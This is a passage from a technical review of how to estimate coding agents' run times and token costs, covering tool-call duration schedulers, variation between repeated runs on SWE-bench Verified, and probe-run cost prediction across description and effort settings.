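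To decide which stage to run early, LLMSched measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when the outcomes are equally likely and zero when one is certain. In the invented example, the first stage lowers the entropy from 0.96 bits to 0.57 bits on average, a reduction of 0.39 bits. The scheduler scores the stage by multiplying this reduction by the range of the later stages' durations, because information about a stage that might take five minutes is more useful than information about one that might take five seconds. With a set probability it runs the stage with the highest score, and otherwise it works on the job with the shortest expected time remaining.

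In simulations with six applications, LLMSched's mean completion time was 14–79% shorter than that of six other schedulers. The 79% reduction was relative to the slowest scheduler on one workload. Relative to the best of the other schedulers on each workload, the reduction was 14–36%. On a real server, LLMSched's mean completion time was 26–66% shorter than that of the other schedulers.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues also removed each part of the scheduler in turn. Replacing the updated estimates with plain historical averages made jobs 5–20% slower, and dropping the preference for informative stages made them 12–21% slower. Updating helped least on the planning workload, where one of the two applications had too few stages to need a network.

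All this depends on the applications having a known set of stages, so that stage 3 in one job corresponds to stage 3 in another. A coding agent's work has no such set of stages. The nearest equivalent is a plan, if the agent writes one before it starts.

### Tool calls grouped by name

Agents do repeat their tool calls, often thousands of times, and two recent schedulers predict how long those calls will take. Their problem is what to do with an agent's conversation while it waits for a tool. The server can hold the conversation in the graphics processor's memory, which blocks other agents, or clear it out and spend time reloading it later. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuum*, hold it for a limited time, and choose the limit that maximises:

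(share of past calls finished within the limit × time saved if the call makes it) − limit

The time saved by holding the conversation includes both reloading and the wait for free memory. Suppose 70% of past calls to a tool took half a second, 20% took 3 seconds and 10% took a minute, and that holding the conversation saves 4 seconds. A limit of half a second gives a net saving of 0.7 × 4 − 0.5 = 2.3 seconds, while a limit of 3 seconds gives only 0.9 × 4 − 3 = 0.6 seconds. The mean call takes about 7 seconds, and a limit set there would lose 3.4 seconds compared with not holding the conversation. If holding saved 20 seconds instead of 4, the best limit would be 3 seconds. The scheduler can choose the limit using the shares of past calls, without predicting how long this particular call will take.

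Continuum uses a tool's own records once it has more than 100 of them. Until then, it uses the combined records of all tools. If those also number 100 or fewer, it uses a fixed limit, calculated as if calls averaged one second.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *TAO*, use a formula instead of a histogram. Their scheduler decides which waiting agents get a place on which server, and it favours agents whose tools are about to return. If a tool gives its own signal, such as a progress report, a timeout or a command to sleep for a set time, TAO uses that. Otherwise it groups past calls by tool name and computes:

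estimate = mean + √(2 × variance × ln(3/δ) ÷ n) + 3 × range × ln(3/δ) ÷ n

Here n is the number of past calls, the range is the longest minus the shortest, and δ is a setting, fixed at 0.2, that controls how cautious the estimate is. A smaller δ gives a larger margin. At 0.2, ln(3/δ) is about 2.71. For a tool with a mean of 10 seconds, a variance of 16 and a range of 10, the estimate depends heavily on how many calls the log holds:

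| Past calls | Margin from the variance | Margin from the range | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.2 s | 16.2 s | 30.4 s |
| 20 | 2.1 s | 4.1 s | 16.1 s |
| 100 | 0.9 s | 0.8 s | 11.7 s |
| 1,000 | 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 10.4 s |

The part of the margin that comes from the range shrinks as 1/n, while the part that comes from the variance shrinks only as 1/√n. With five calls, the range accounts for most of the margin and pushes the estimate above the longest recorded call, which can't have exceeded 20 seconds given this mean and range.

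The formula comes from a statistical bound on the mean. If calls are independent and the range is known in advance, the true mean lies within the margin at least 80% of the time. The estimate therefore approaches the mean as records accumulate, however spread out the calls are. Suppose 32 of 100 calls took 5 seconds, 36 took 10 and 32 took 15. These calls match the figures above, so the estimate is 11.7 seconds. Nearly a third of them took longer, so the estimate would make a poor timeout. Li, Ye and colleagues state that the margin is a scheduling heuristic and gives no calibrated coverage for an individual call.

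Even the bound on the mean is unreliable for tools with heavy-tailed durations, because the formula uses the range seen so far and the next call may take far longer. The estimate can also jump sharply when there are very few records. If the first call takes 5 seconds, the estimate is 5 seconds, but if the second takes 15 seconds, the estimate rises to 62 seconds.

TAO estimates the time remaining by subtracting elapsed time from the predicted duration, with a minimum of zero. In the turn lengths logged from Claude Code, however, a turn that has already run long usually has more time left than a new one. TAO limits the effect of this error by checking overdue calls only occasionally instead of treating them as always about to return.

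### What the estimates bought

TAO cut task latency by up to 26.8% and the wait for the first token by up to 36.3% compared with the best rival scheduler. These gains come from the whole system, which also tracks how much of each conversation is still in memory and plans all placements together. To measure the effect of the tool estimates alone, Li, Ye and colleagues switched them on and off while 32 agents at a time worked on software bugs. With the estimates on, servers produced 4.03% more tokens per second, and the delay between a tool finishing and the model's first token was 10.88% shorter. That delay was about a fifth of a second without the estimates, so a single agent's user would hardly notice the difference.

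The 4% difference may be partly noise. Output was 1,418 tokens per second with everything on, 1,363 without the tool estimates, and 1,374 without both the tool estimates and the tracking of conversations in memory. Removing two useful parts should not give higher output than removing one, unless the parts interfere with each other or output varies by about 1% between runs.

Over 10,967 completed calls, the mean error was 0.41 seconds, and 82.9% of predictions were within half a second. These figures make the predictions look more precise than they are, because most tool calls in the TraceLab logs took under a second, and a constant guess of half a second would be within half a second of all of those. A crude estimate is enough, though, because the prediction is only needed to tell whether a tool will return within the next second.

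Continuum's gains are larger, but they too come from the full system. Li, Zhang and colleagues report that it cut delays by a factor of 1.12 to 3.66 across three combinations of hardware and model, and by a factor of up to 8.18 on one company's test servers.

### When the name is a poor guide

When a tool is new and has no records, Continuum and TAO both use the records of all tools, which amounts to assuming that the new tool is typical. If there are no records at all, TAO uses a default of 5 seconds. A team running a new kind of task for the first time also has no records of it, so its estimate should have the same spread as all the run times in its log.

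Very different jobs can also be recorded under the same name. Continuum uses the first word of a command as the tool's name, and the slowest 10% of calls named "cd" took 94.1% of the total time for those calls. Changing folder with cd is nearly instant, but agents often write one line that changes folder and then runs the tests, and the whole line is probably logged as "cd". For a tool that fetches web pages, the slowest 10% of calls took 52.5% of the time. In the same traces of coding agents, the average tool call took 0.9 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.6 seconds.

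Grouping jobs by a more specific name helps prediction, up to a point. The Google log's label, for example, is built from the program and its parameters. For an agent's commands, this might mean skipping "cd" and using the name of the main program. If names are too specific, every group has a single record. Kuchnik and colleagues found that some systems generate a unique name for each job, which makes the name useless for prediction. Some newer schedulers, such as AgentDecarbonizer and TokenCast, use the text of the task instead.

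The third failure is harder to notice because a job can keep its name while the software or hardware behind it changes. Jajoo and colleagues cite a large Microsoft cluster where, within one month, developers updated the software behind more than half of the recurring jobs. The same job also ran 40% slower or faster depending on which of two types of machine it ran on. The models behind agents change at least as often. When a team switches models, it should probably discard its records of generation time and keep its records of tool time, since a test suite takes the same time whichever model starts it. The new model may run the suite more or less often, so the team needs fresh data on total time.

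Discarding old records can also reduce accuracy, and the evidence on how much to keep is mixed. Jajoo and colleagues found that 3Sigma generally did better with a shorter history, and the best window they tried was 3 days for the Google logs and 14 days for Two Sigma's. Kuchnik and colleagues found that accuracy kept improving as the records grew, and on Mustang this continued for years. A team can choose a window for its own log by testing several on past runs, as it does when choosing a grouping.

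Jajoo and colleagues' scheduler, SLearn, ran about 3% of a job's tasks first and predicted the run time of the rest from those. It could do this because jobs on their clusters were made of many similar tasks. Its median errors on the three logs were 19%, 14% and 52%, compared with 37%, 21% and 72% for 3Sigma. Average completion times improved by factors of 1.28, 1.56 and 1.32, even though most of each job had to wait for the sampled tasks to finish. The typical job gained little, and on Two Sigma's log it finished slightly later.

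Their analysis also gives a formula for blending the sample with the history, much as one would blend a narrow group with a wide one:

estimate = (m × sample mean ÷ S² + historical mean ÷ H²) ÷ (m ÷ S² + 1 ÷ H²)

Here m is the number of sampled tasks, S is the standard deviation between tasks within one job, and H is the standard deviation between the averages of similar past jobs. Suppose a team wants agents to apply the same change to 200 files. Similar past changes averaged 10 minutes per file, with an H of 6 minutes. Files within one change differ with an S of 4 minutes, and a trial on four files averages 18 minutes. The estimate is 17.2 minutes per file, or about 57 hours of agent time for all 200. The past changes have little effect on this estimate because the four-file average predicts the time for this change better than they do. If S were 24 minutes, the trial average would be much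 less reliable, and the estimate would be 11.6 minutes per file.

Most agent tasks are single tasks, which can't be sampled the way a batch of 200 files can. For those, the counterpart of S is how much the run time varies when the same agent repeats the same task.

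## Eight models on SWE-bench Verified: how much repeated runs of one task differ

Much of what researchers know about the variation between an agent's runs of one task comes from token counts rather than measured times. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects. Each model attempted every issue four times in the same harness, OpenHands, for a total of 16,000 runs. The results are in tokens, which have to serve as a proxy for time.

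### From tokens to minutes

A run that uses twice as many tokens as another takes twice as long only if the model is served at a steady speed, the agent spends little time waiting for tools, and output tokens make up the same share of the total in both runs.

Serving speed can differ a great deal. The testing company Vals AI ran the model GLM-4.7 on this benchmark and reports an average of 6 minutes 6 seconds per task (*SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues ran the same model in the same harness on their own AMD processors and averaged 41.6 minutes (*Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, 2026). The model solved about 70% of the tasks both times, so the work was probably similar. Speed varies less within a single service, but changes in load still add variation in minutes that does not show up in token counts.

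Estimates of tool time on this benchmark also differ. Zhou and colleagues put it at under 5% of run time, while *TomasuLLM* (2026) reports 35% on 100 sampled tasks. In *AgentCgroup*, tools took between 0% and 86% of the time on individual coding tasks, excluding setup. If tools take 35% of a run, and a repeat needs twice the model time but the same tool time, the repeat takes only 65% longer.

The third condition almost never holds, because each call to the model includes the whole conversation so far. Caching makes the repeated text cheaper but does not reduce the number of tokens processed (*FlowPlan*, 2026). If each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, a run of 20 calls processes 420,000 tokens and a run of 30 calls processes 930,000, or 2.2 times as many. If all calls take about the same time, the longer run takes only 1.5 times as long. Token ratios therefore probably overstate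 time ratios when the difference comes from the number of calls.

### Tasks compared with repeats

Averaged over all models and runs, the task that used the most tokens used about 7 million more than the task that used the fewest. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, put the average for a task on this benchmark at around 4 million tokens. If the task averages are lognormal, those two figures imply a geometric SD between tasks of roughly 1.3, with the highest average about five times the lowest.

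For each model and task, Bai and colleagues divided the cost of the most expensive of four runs by the cost of the cheapest. The ratio averaged about 2. The largest and smallest of four draws from a lognormal distribution are on average 2.06 standard deviations apart on the log scale, so a ratio of 2 implies a geometric standard deviation of about 2^(1/2.06), or 1.4.

On this benchmark, running the same task again changes the token count about as much as switching to another task. In the developers' logs described earlier, most of the spread came from differences between tasks, but SWE-bench Verified covers a far narrower group of tasks. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), 87% of them are bug fixes and nearly half come from a single project, Django. Much of the remaining uncertainty is therefore variation between an agent's runs of the same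 task, which dividing the tasks into finer groups cannot remove. The comparison between rerunning and switching tasks is rough, because averaging over eight models hides tasks that are hard for only one of them.

The ratio between the highest and lowest token use among repeated runs of a task grows with the number of runs, so ratios from studies with different numbers of runs must be converted to a common measure before they can be compared. Trivedi and Schmitt ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code ten times on each version of 33 tasks, and the largest run typically used about 2.5 times the input tokens of the smallest. The underlying spread is slightly smaller than Bai and colleagues found, although the ratio is larger, because ten draws typically span 3.08 standard deviations and fewer draws span less. It nearly matches the spread in cost that Smékal measured for Kimi K3.

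| | Repeats | Most expensive ÷ cheapest | Geometric SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, eight models | 4 | 2 | about 1.4 |
| Trivedi and Schmitt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 2.5 | about 1.35 |
| Smékal, Kimi K3 | 15 | – | 1.34 |

Trivedi and Schmitt's data also allow a check on the lognormal. Before averaging, they dropped the 9.7% of runs that were more than 50% away from their group's median. A lognormal with a geometric SD of 1.35 predicts 9.6%.

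There is less evidence on how much repeated runs differ in minutes. A geometric SD of 1.4 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 37% of the median, which is near the middle of the 7–85% range that the AgentSpy tests found for run time. The larger timing study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko can't be used to measure this variation, because each agent ran each task only once per requested duration.

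### The factor of 30

Bai and colleagues also report that runs on the same task can differ by up to a factor of 30. This doesn't conflict with the factor of 2, which is an average over 500 tasks. But a factor of 30 is too large to come from ordinary variation alone. If every task had a geometric SD of 1.4, the widest gap among all 4,000 groups of four runs would be about a factor of 7.

So some tasks must be much less predictable than others, or some runs must go wrong in ways that ordinary variation doesn't explain. A ratio of 30 could come from comparing a normal run of 3 million tokens with one where the agent quit after 100,000, or from an agent that got stuck in a loop and used far more than normal. The paper doesn't identify the task or the model behind the figure, which may even compare runs by different models. On Trivedi and Schmitt's most extreme task, ten runs on one version of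 the software used between 1.4 million and 10.6 million input tokens, and ten on the other version used between 1.8 million and 14.3 million. On each version, the largest run used nearly 8 times as many input tokens as the smallest.

A deadline calls for a high percentile, so neither 2 nor 30 is a suitable margin. Four runs aren't enough to estimate a single task's P90, because there is a 66% chance (0.9^4) that none of them exceeds it. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran each pairing 52 times, which still leaves only about five runs above the 90th percentile. Running each of Bai and colleagues' models 52 times on every task would take 208,000 runs in total.

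The practical alternative is to take the centre from the task's own runs and the spread from all tasks together:

P90 ≈ geometric mean of the n runs × (geometric SD)^(1.28 × √(1 + 1/n))

The square root allows for error in the centre, which is estimated from only a few runs. With four runs and a geometric SD of 1.4, P90 is about 1.6 times the geometric mean of those runs. The formula assumes that the task is about as variable as most, and it does not work for P99, which depends mostly on the rare runs that go badly wrong.

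### Why expensive tasks vary more

The tasks that used the most tokens on average also varied most from run to run, partly because the variation grows in proportion to the average. If runs typically fall within a factor of 1.4 of the centre, a typical high run is 0.4 million tokens above the centre for a task centred on 1 million, and 2.8 million above for one centred on 7 million. Smékal's costs nearly followed this pattern.

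Resending the conversation with every call adds to the effect. In the example above, going from 20 calls to 30 adds 510,000 tokens. Going from 80 to 90 adds 1.71 million, over three times as many, because each extra call resends a much longer conversation.

Harder tasks are also more likely to have mixed outcomes, with one run finding the fix quickly and another searching until it gives up. Bai and colleagues pool all eight models when they measure each task's spread, so the measure includes differences between models, which probably also grow with task size.

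### Difficulty labels as a grouping

Every task in SWE-bench Verified has a label estimating how long a person would need. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 issues, 500 of which are in the benchmark. They estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. These estimates may be low. Brand and Denain report that when METR had engineers fix four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

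Labels are a convenient way to group tasks for prediction, but Bai and colleagues found only a loose tendency for agents to use more tokens on the tasks that people find slow, with a Kendall's tau of 0.32. Kendall's tau is the share of task pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so it is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no association. With the usual correction for tasks that share a label, 0.32 means that in about 71% of pairs with different labels, the task labeled as taking longer used more tokens, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

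Token use overlaps even between the tasks with the shortest and longest time labels. Of the 194 tasks labelled under 15 minutes, 13 (6.7%) used more tokens than the average task labelled over an hour. Of the 45 tasks labelled over an hour, 5 (11.1%) used fewer tokens than the average task labelled under 15 minutes.

Those two percentages allow a rough estimate of how much a label improves a forecast. If token use is lognormal with the same spread under every label, the typical "over 1 hour" task is about 1.4 standard deviations above the typical "under 15 minutes" task on the log scale. If the middle group is also halfway between them, the labels account for only about 15% of the variation between tasks. Forecasting a task's average token use from the average for its label, instead of the overall average, would then narrow the range around the estimate by about 8%. The gain is smaller for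 a single run, because the label accounts for none of the variation between runs of the same task. The agents' own forecasts, which Bai and colleagues also collected, were not much better, with correlations of at most 0.39.

The labels do track the size of the human fix, however. Brand and Denain found that it changed an average of 5 lines for tasks labelled under 15 minutes, 14 for those between 15 minutes and an hour, and 50 for those between one and four hours. But writing the fix is a minority of an agent's work, and even a one-line fix may require a long search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 34% of its rounds editing and debugging, 30% searching and reading code, 17% testing, and the rest on setting up and finishing.

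The labels are better at predicting success, at least for weaker models. In Zhou and colleagues' runs, the small model GLM-4.7-Flash solved 62% of the easiest group, 36% of the middle group and 2% of the hardest. They used these runs to simulate a system that tries the small model first and restarts with the larger GLM-4.7 if it fails or runs out of time. This saved 16.4% of the processor time. A system that knew every label in advance and sent the hardest tasks straight to the larger model saved 17.9%.

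### Which model, and whether it fails

The choice of model predicted token use more reliably. On the same tasks, Kimi K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. To check whether this was because some models struggled with hard tasks, Bai and colleagues looked separately at the 230 tasks that every model solved and the 100 that every model failed. The models ranked in much the same order by token use on both sets.

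A team that has token records from one model and wants to switch to another can run both on the same few dozen tasks and scale the old records by the ratio of tokens used. Using the same tasks keeps differences between tasks out of the comparison. The ratio applies only to tokens, so run times need to be measured separately. In Vals AI's table, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash use almost the same number of tokens per task, 781,000 and 793,000, but Luna takes 3 minutes 21 seconds and Flash takes 1 hour 4 minutes.

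Models generally used more tokens on tasks they all failed than on tasks they all solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that agents have no reliable way to recognise a task they can't solve, so they keep exploring and retrying. Tasks that all eight models fail are probably also longer, which would account for some of the difference.

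Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern in clock time. Tasks the small model could solve tended to finish within a limited period, while those it couldn't often ran until the time limit. The GPT-5.4 agent on ClawBench, however, gave up early, and its failures were shorter than its successes. Whether failures lengthen the tail depends on whether the agent gives up or keeps trying.

A team usually knows its failure rate, even though it can't predict which runs will fail. Suppose successful runs take 10 minutes, failed runs take 40, and one run in five fails. The mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 40 = 16 minutes, and failures account for half of the total time. The median is 10 minutes and P90 is 40, because the slowest fifth of runs are all failures. If the failure rate drops to 5%, P90 falls to 10 minutes, although neither kind of run has become faster. The fourfold difference between failed and successful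 runs in this example comes from an earlier study, SWE-Effi, which Trivedi and Schmitt cite as finding that failed attempts consumed four times as much as successful ones on average.

### What happens in the most expensive runs

Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a task from cheapest to most expensive. The second-cheapest runs were slightly more accurate than the cheapest, but accuracy did not improve further in the more expensive runs. Agents in those runs were much more likely to view or edit files they had already viewed or edited. Even on the tasks that every model solved, about half of the file actions by Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-Coder were repeats. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), which reviews this literature, also describes retry loops and agents that keep working after they have a passing solution.

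Some of this association is automatic, because a longer run has more chances to open a file twice. Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment comes closer to testing whether the repeats matter. They prepared cleaner and messier versions of the same software and gave the agent the same tasks in both. In the cleaner version, the agent returned 34% less often to files it had already edited, but it used only 7.1% fewer input tokens. On tasks centred on one complicated piece of code, it returned 20% less often and used 1.8% more input tokens. Returning to files therefore looks more like a sign that a run is going badly than the main reason it uses many tokens.

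A harness could still count repeated edits and raise its estimate of the time remaining as the count climbs. None of these studies tested such a rule, and it would help only after the run had started.

### How well the figures have aged

All eight models date from 2025, and newer versions have replaced them. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5 solved 69% of SWE-bench Verified and Claude Opus 5 solved 97%. Vals AI has since retired the benchmark because scores no longer distinguished the models. Claude Opus 5 also solved 90% of the tasks labelled one to four hours, so the labels are now of little use even for predicting success. Failures produce the long tail, and there are now so few that it must have shrunk on these tasks, though it presumably reappears on the harder work that people now give to agents.

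The token levels are also out of date, and they depended on the harness as well as the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.36 million tokens per task in Vals AI's minimal harness, compared with an average of 4 million across models in OpenHands. The variation between repeats seems to have changed much less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K3, both released in 2026, had geometric SDs of about 1.35, close to the 1.4 for the 2025 models, even though the three studies used different tasks and harnesses.

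## Kimi K3 on five coding tasks: adjusting an estimate for task description, effort and one trial run

How much work an agent does depends partly on how fully the request describes the task and on the thinking effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before it acts. The user knows both before starting the agent. Smékal measured their effects on Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and tested whether one cheap trial run, or probe run, could predict what a new task would cost.

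### Twelve descriptions of each bug

Smékal took five tasks from SWE-bench Verified and prepared twelve descriptions of each. The full description has eight sections, including a user story (what a user needs and why), acceptance scenarios (specific cases that the fix must handle), requirements and success criteria. Seven versions each remove one part, and two keep only a few parts. Another is just the output of the failing test, which an engineer in a hurry might paste in. The last contains the finished fix and an instruction to apply it. Runs with this version cost 5–19% as much as runs with the full description, and Smékal left it out of the analysis because real requests seldom include the answer.

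Kimi K3 worked from every description at low, high and maximum effort, 15 times each, for a total of 2,700 runs. It used mini-swe-agent, a small harness that gives the model only a command line. Smékal recorded each run's cost in dollars and its number of steps, where a step is one call to the model and the commands it issues. (The paper calls these "turns", but they are far shorter than the turns in Claude Code's logs.)

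The first version of the experiment stopped runs after 60 steps. Runs with short descriptions took more steps, so the limit cut them off more often and would have understated how much work they required. Smékal reran the affected runs with a limit of 120 steps, and 108 of the 112 finished.

### What the description changes

Cutting the full description down to a bare user story raised cost by 29.7% on average and the number of steps by 16.4%. The increase in cost was much larger on one task than on the others:

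| Task | Median cost | Effect of a bare user story on cost | Cost at maximum effort ÷ cost at low |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn-14053 | $0.11 | +13% | 3.6 |
| astropy-14365 | $0.18 | +16% | 6.5 |
| xarray-7393 | $0.46 | +115% | 6.0 |
| astropy-13579 | $0.72 | +24% | 4.4 |
| django-15503 | $1.16 | +21% | 4.2 |

Without the xarray task, the average increase would be about 18%. Smékal's 90% interval for the average runs from 5.1% to 58.7%, and a 95% interval would just include zero. Someone estimating a new task from a terse request could reasonably add 20–30%, but should also widen the range in case the task is like the xarray one.

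Removing any one of the requirements, assumptions, edge cases, key entities or success criteria from the task description lowered cost by 2.4% to 5.4%, which is too little to tell from noise. Removing the acceptance scenarios increased the number of steps by 7.0%, even though the success criteria state much the same requirement in general terms. Smékal concludes that a description helps when it states concretely which cases must pass.

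The other results fit this explanation. The four versions without any worked case cost 10–30% more than the full description, although for three of them the interval includes zero. The failing test output, which contains a concrete case, was the cheapest of the eleven descriptions on four of the five tasks at low effort. It was also longer than the full description on three tasks, so the length of a request would be a poor predictor. Whether the request includes a specific failing case is probably a better one. Finer distinctions aren't worth making, because 15 repeats per setting were too few to rank the eleven descriptions reliably.

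Some instructions change the amount of work far more than missing detail does. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, varied the wording of requests on 24 small coding tasks while keeping the goal and tests the same. Asking the agent to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best one multiplied reasoning tokens by 2.4 to 7.4 across six open-weight models, but the agents solved no more tasks. Repeating the task in more words had almost no effect on cost. An estimate based on past runs should therefore use runs with similar instructions as well as similar tasks.

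### What thinking effort changes

Effort had a much larger effect than description. The geometric mean cost of a run rose from $0.117 at low effort to $0.561 at maximum, a factor of 4.8. The factor was between 3.6 and 6.5 on every task, including the easy ones.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in eight models and describes effort as a fixed multiplier on computation. Agents at high effort did not cut back on tasks they could also solve at low effort. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on such tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at its second-highest setting. Each call involved more reasoning, and the number of calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4.

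The multiplier depends on the kind of work, however. Between the same two settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's cost rose by a factor of only 2.5 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and 4.2 on DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks. Turning reasoning off can make a run longer. In one of Sun and colleagues' comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task with no reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, and the runs without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much. A team should therefore take its effort multipliers from records of tasks like its own.

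### Why description matters less at high effort

At low effort, the most expensive of the eleven descriptions cost 2.13 times as much as the cheapest. The ratio fell to 1.67 at high effort and 1.61 at maximum. Removing the acceptance scenarios increased the number of steps by 20.1% at low effort, 4.5% at high and 2.1% at maximum.

Smékal's explanation is that detail in the request and reasoning by the model can substitute for each other, but only when the model does little reasoning. At low effort, an agent without a worked example has to do extra work to find out exactly what is broken, and a good description saves that work. At maximum effort, the agent reasons at length whatever the request contains, so the same detail saves little work. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly, and on one of the five tasks the ratio hardly changed.

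The description changes the dollar cost more at high effort than at low effort. If the most expensive description is above the average by the same factor that the cheapest is below it, the gap between them is about 9 cents at low effort and 27 cents at maximum. Likewise, a vague request may add a larger percentage to a short run but more minutes to a long one.

### One margin for cheap and expensive settings

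The wording of the task description had no measurable effect on the variation between identical runs, which had a geometric standard deviation of 1.34. The median for each description was between 1.29 and 1.40, and the values for individual tasks overlapped heavily. A clearer request can make runs cheaper on average, but it doesn't make them more consistent in relative terms.

Smékal plotted the spread in dollars against average cost on logarithmic scales and found a slope of 1.08, where 1 would mean exact proportionality. A setting that costs ten times as much therefore has about 12 times the spread.

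This allows one multiplicative margin for every setting. If costs are lognormal, 90% of runs cost less than 1.34^1.28, or 1.45, times the centre. That limit is $0.17 for a setting centred on $0.117 and $0.82 for one centred on $0.561. A fixed allowance of $0.10 would be about twice the margin for the cheaper setting and less than half the margin for the more expensive one. The factor of 1.45 describes a typical setting, so it does not cover the 30-fold extremes that Bai and colleagues reported.

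### Predicting every setting from one probe run

The prediction method separates a task's overall cost from the relative costs of its settings. Each task has 33 settings, each a combination of description and effort. The method works on logarithms of cost, in four steps.

1. For each of four tasks with full records, calculate the average log cost over all 33 settings. Subtract it from each setting's own log cost to find how far that setting lies above or below the task's average.
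2. Average these differences over the four tasks. This gives one number per setting, such as −0.7 for a cheap setting or +0.4 for an expensive one.
3. Run the new task once at a cheap setting. Smékal used the full description at low effort. Subtract that setting's number from the log of the probe's cost to get the new task's level.
4. Add the number for any other setting to the level, and convert back from logs to get the predicted cost.

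Suppose the probe costs $0.11, its setting's number is −0.7, and the setting to be predicted has +0.4:

| | Log | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the probe | −2.21 | 0.11 |
| Level of the task: −2.21 − (−0.7) | −1.51 | 0.22 |
| Prediction: −1.51 + 0.4 | −1.11 | 0.33 |
| Prediction × 1.9 | | 0.63 |

The two settings are 1.1 apart on the log scale, which is a factor of 3, so the predicted cost is three times the cost of the probe. Multiplying this prediction by 1.9 gives the budget. Smékal chose 1.9 so that the true cost fell below the budget in 90% of the settings tested.

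That true cost is the geometric mean of a setting's run costs, and the cost of a single run also varies around it by the factor of 1.34. If both errors are lognormal and independent, a budget that covers 90% of single runs needs a multiplier of about 2.1, or $0.69 in the example.

### How well the probe worked

Smékal tested the method by holding out each task in turn, which gave 160 settings to predict:

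| Probe runs | Cost of probes | Median error | Settings within 50% | Multiplier for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 161% | 25% | – |
| 1 | $0.11 | 36% | 67% | 1.9 |
| 3 | $0.34 | 29% | 74% | 1.8 |
| 10 | $1.13 | 25% | 76% | 1.7 |

The 161% figure somewhat overstates the probe's benefit. With no probe, Smékal's equations set the task's level to zero on the log scale, which is one dollar. The average level of the other four tasks would be a more natural guess and, judging by the median costs of the five tasks, would have reduced the typical error to about 75%. But percentage error understates how far off low guesses are, because a prediction can't be more than 100% too low. The typical prediction from that guess would still be off by a factor of about 2.5, compared with roughly 1.4 after one probe, so the probe is a large improvement over either guess.

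One trial run also raised the correlation between predicted and actual run costs from 0.08 to 0.72. In Bai and colleagues' experiment, the agents' own forecasts reached at most 0.39. Smékal's five tasks were probably easier to tell apart than the 500 in that experiment because their median costs differ by a factor of ten, and a wider range of tasks raises the correlation.

### Why more probes help little

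Using ten probes instead of one reduces the median error only from 36% to 25%. More probes average out the variation between identical runs, but they can't reduce the error that comes from assuming the new task responds to effort and description as the other four did.

The cost of the astropy-14365 task rose by a factor of 6.5 from low to maximum effort, while the other four tasks averaged 4.5. Multiplying its exact low-effort cost by 4.5 would therefore give a maximum-effort prediction about 31% too low. The same calculation for scikit-learn-14053 gives a prediction 43% too high.

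The size of this mismatch can be worked out from the multipliers in the table. If both errors are lognormal:

multiplier = e^(1.28 × √(mismatch² + noise² ÷ number of probes))

Here noise is the log of 1.34, or 0.29. A mismatch of 0.41, a factor of 1.5, gives multipliers of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7 for one, three and ten probes, matching Smékal's results. With unlimited probes the multiplier would still be about 1.7.

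A second probe would probably be more useful at a different effort setting, such as maximum, than as a repeat of the first, because the two together would measure how effort affects this task. Smékal did not test this, and a probe at maximum effort costs nearly five times as much as one at low effort.

### When a probe is worth running

A probe is a complete attempt at the task. Four of Smékal's five tasks had solve rates of 98% or more, so the probe would usually have fixed the bug and left nothing to predict. The method is therefore most useful when the same kind of job will run many times, such as a nightly report, or when someone wants to compare settings before choosing one.

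It also suits a task that the agent has just failed at low effort. Sun and colleagues tested a policy of starting every task at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if a check showed that the first attempt had failed. Under this policy, Kimi K3 solved 84.3% of the Terminal-Bench tasks, compared with 73.0% at maximum effort alone, and cost 30.5% less. The failed first attempt can be used to estimate the retry at no extra cost, but the estimate may be too high because failed runs tend to cost more.

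Retrying this way also changes the distribution of run times. Kimi K3 solved 77.5% of the Terminal-Bench tasks at low effort. If a low-effort run takes 5 minutes and a maximum-effort run takes 24, about three quarters of tasks end after 5 minutes and the rest after 29, so the median is 5 minutes and P90 is 29. No single centre and spread describes this well, so tasks solved at low effort and tasks that need a retry should be estimated separately.

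### Five tasks and few failures

The 90% coverage is based on 160 settings, but these come from only five tasks, and all the settings of one task share its probe and its peculiarities. One more task as unusual as the xarray one could change the multiplier noticeably. Trivedi and Schmitt saw similar differences between tasks when they compared cleaner and messier versions of the same code. Cleaner code changed input tokens by a median of −4.5%, but the effect on individual tasks ranged from −47% to +44%.

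The experiment also used only one model, which succeeded in almost every run. Smékal found no measurable effect of task description on the solve rate, but an effect would be hard to detect with so few failures. On harder tasks, effort does affect success. In Sun and colleagues' tests on SWE-Bench Pro, with the known fixes removed from the software's history, Kimi K3 solved 54.5% of tasks at low effort and 70.5% at maximum.

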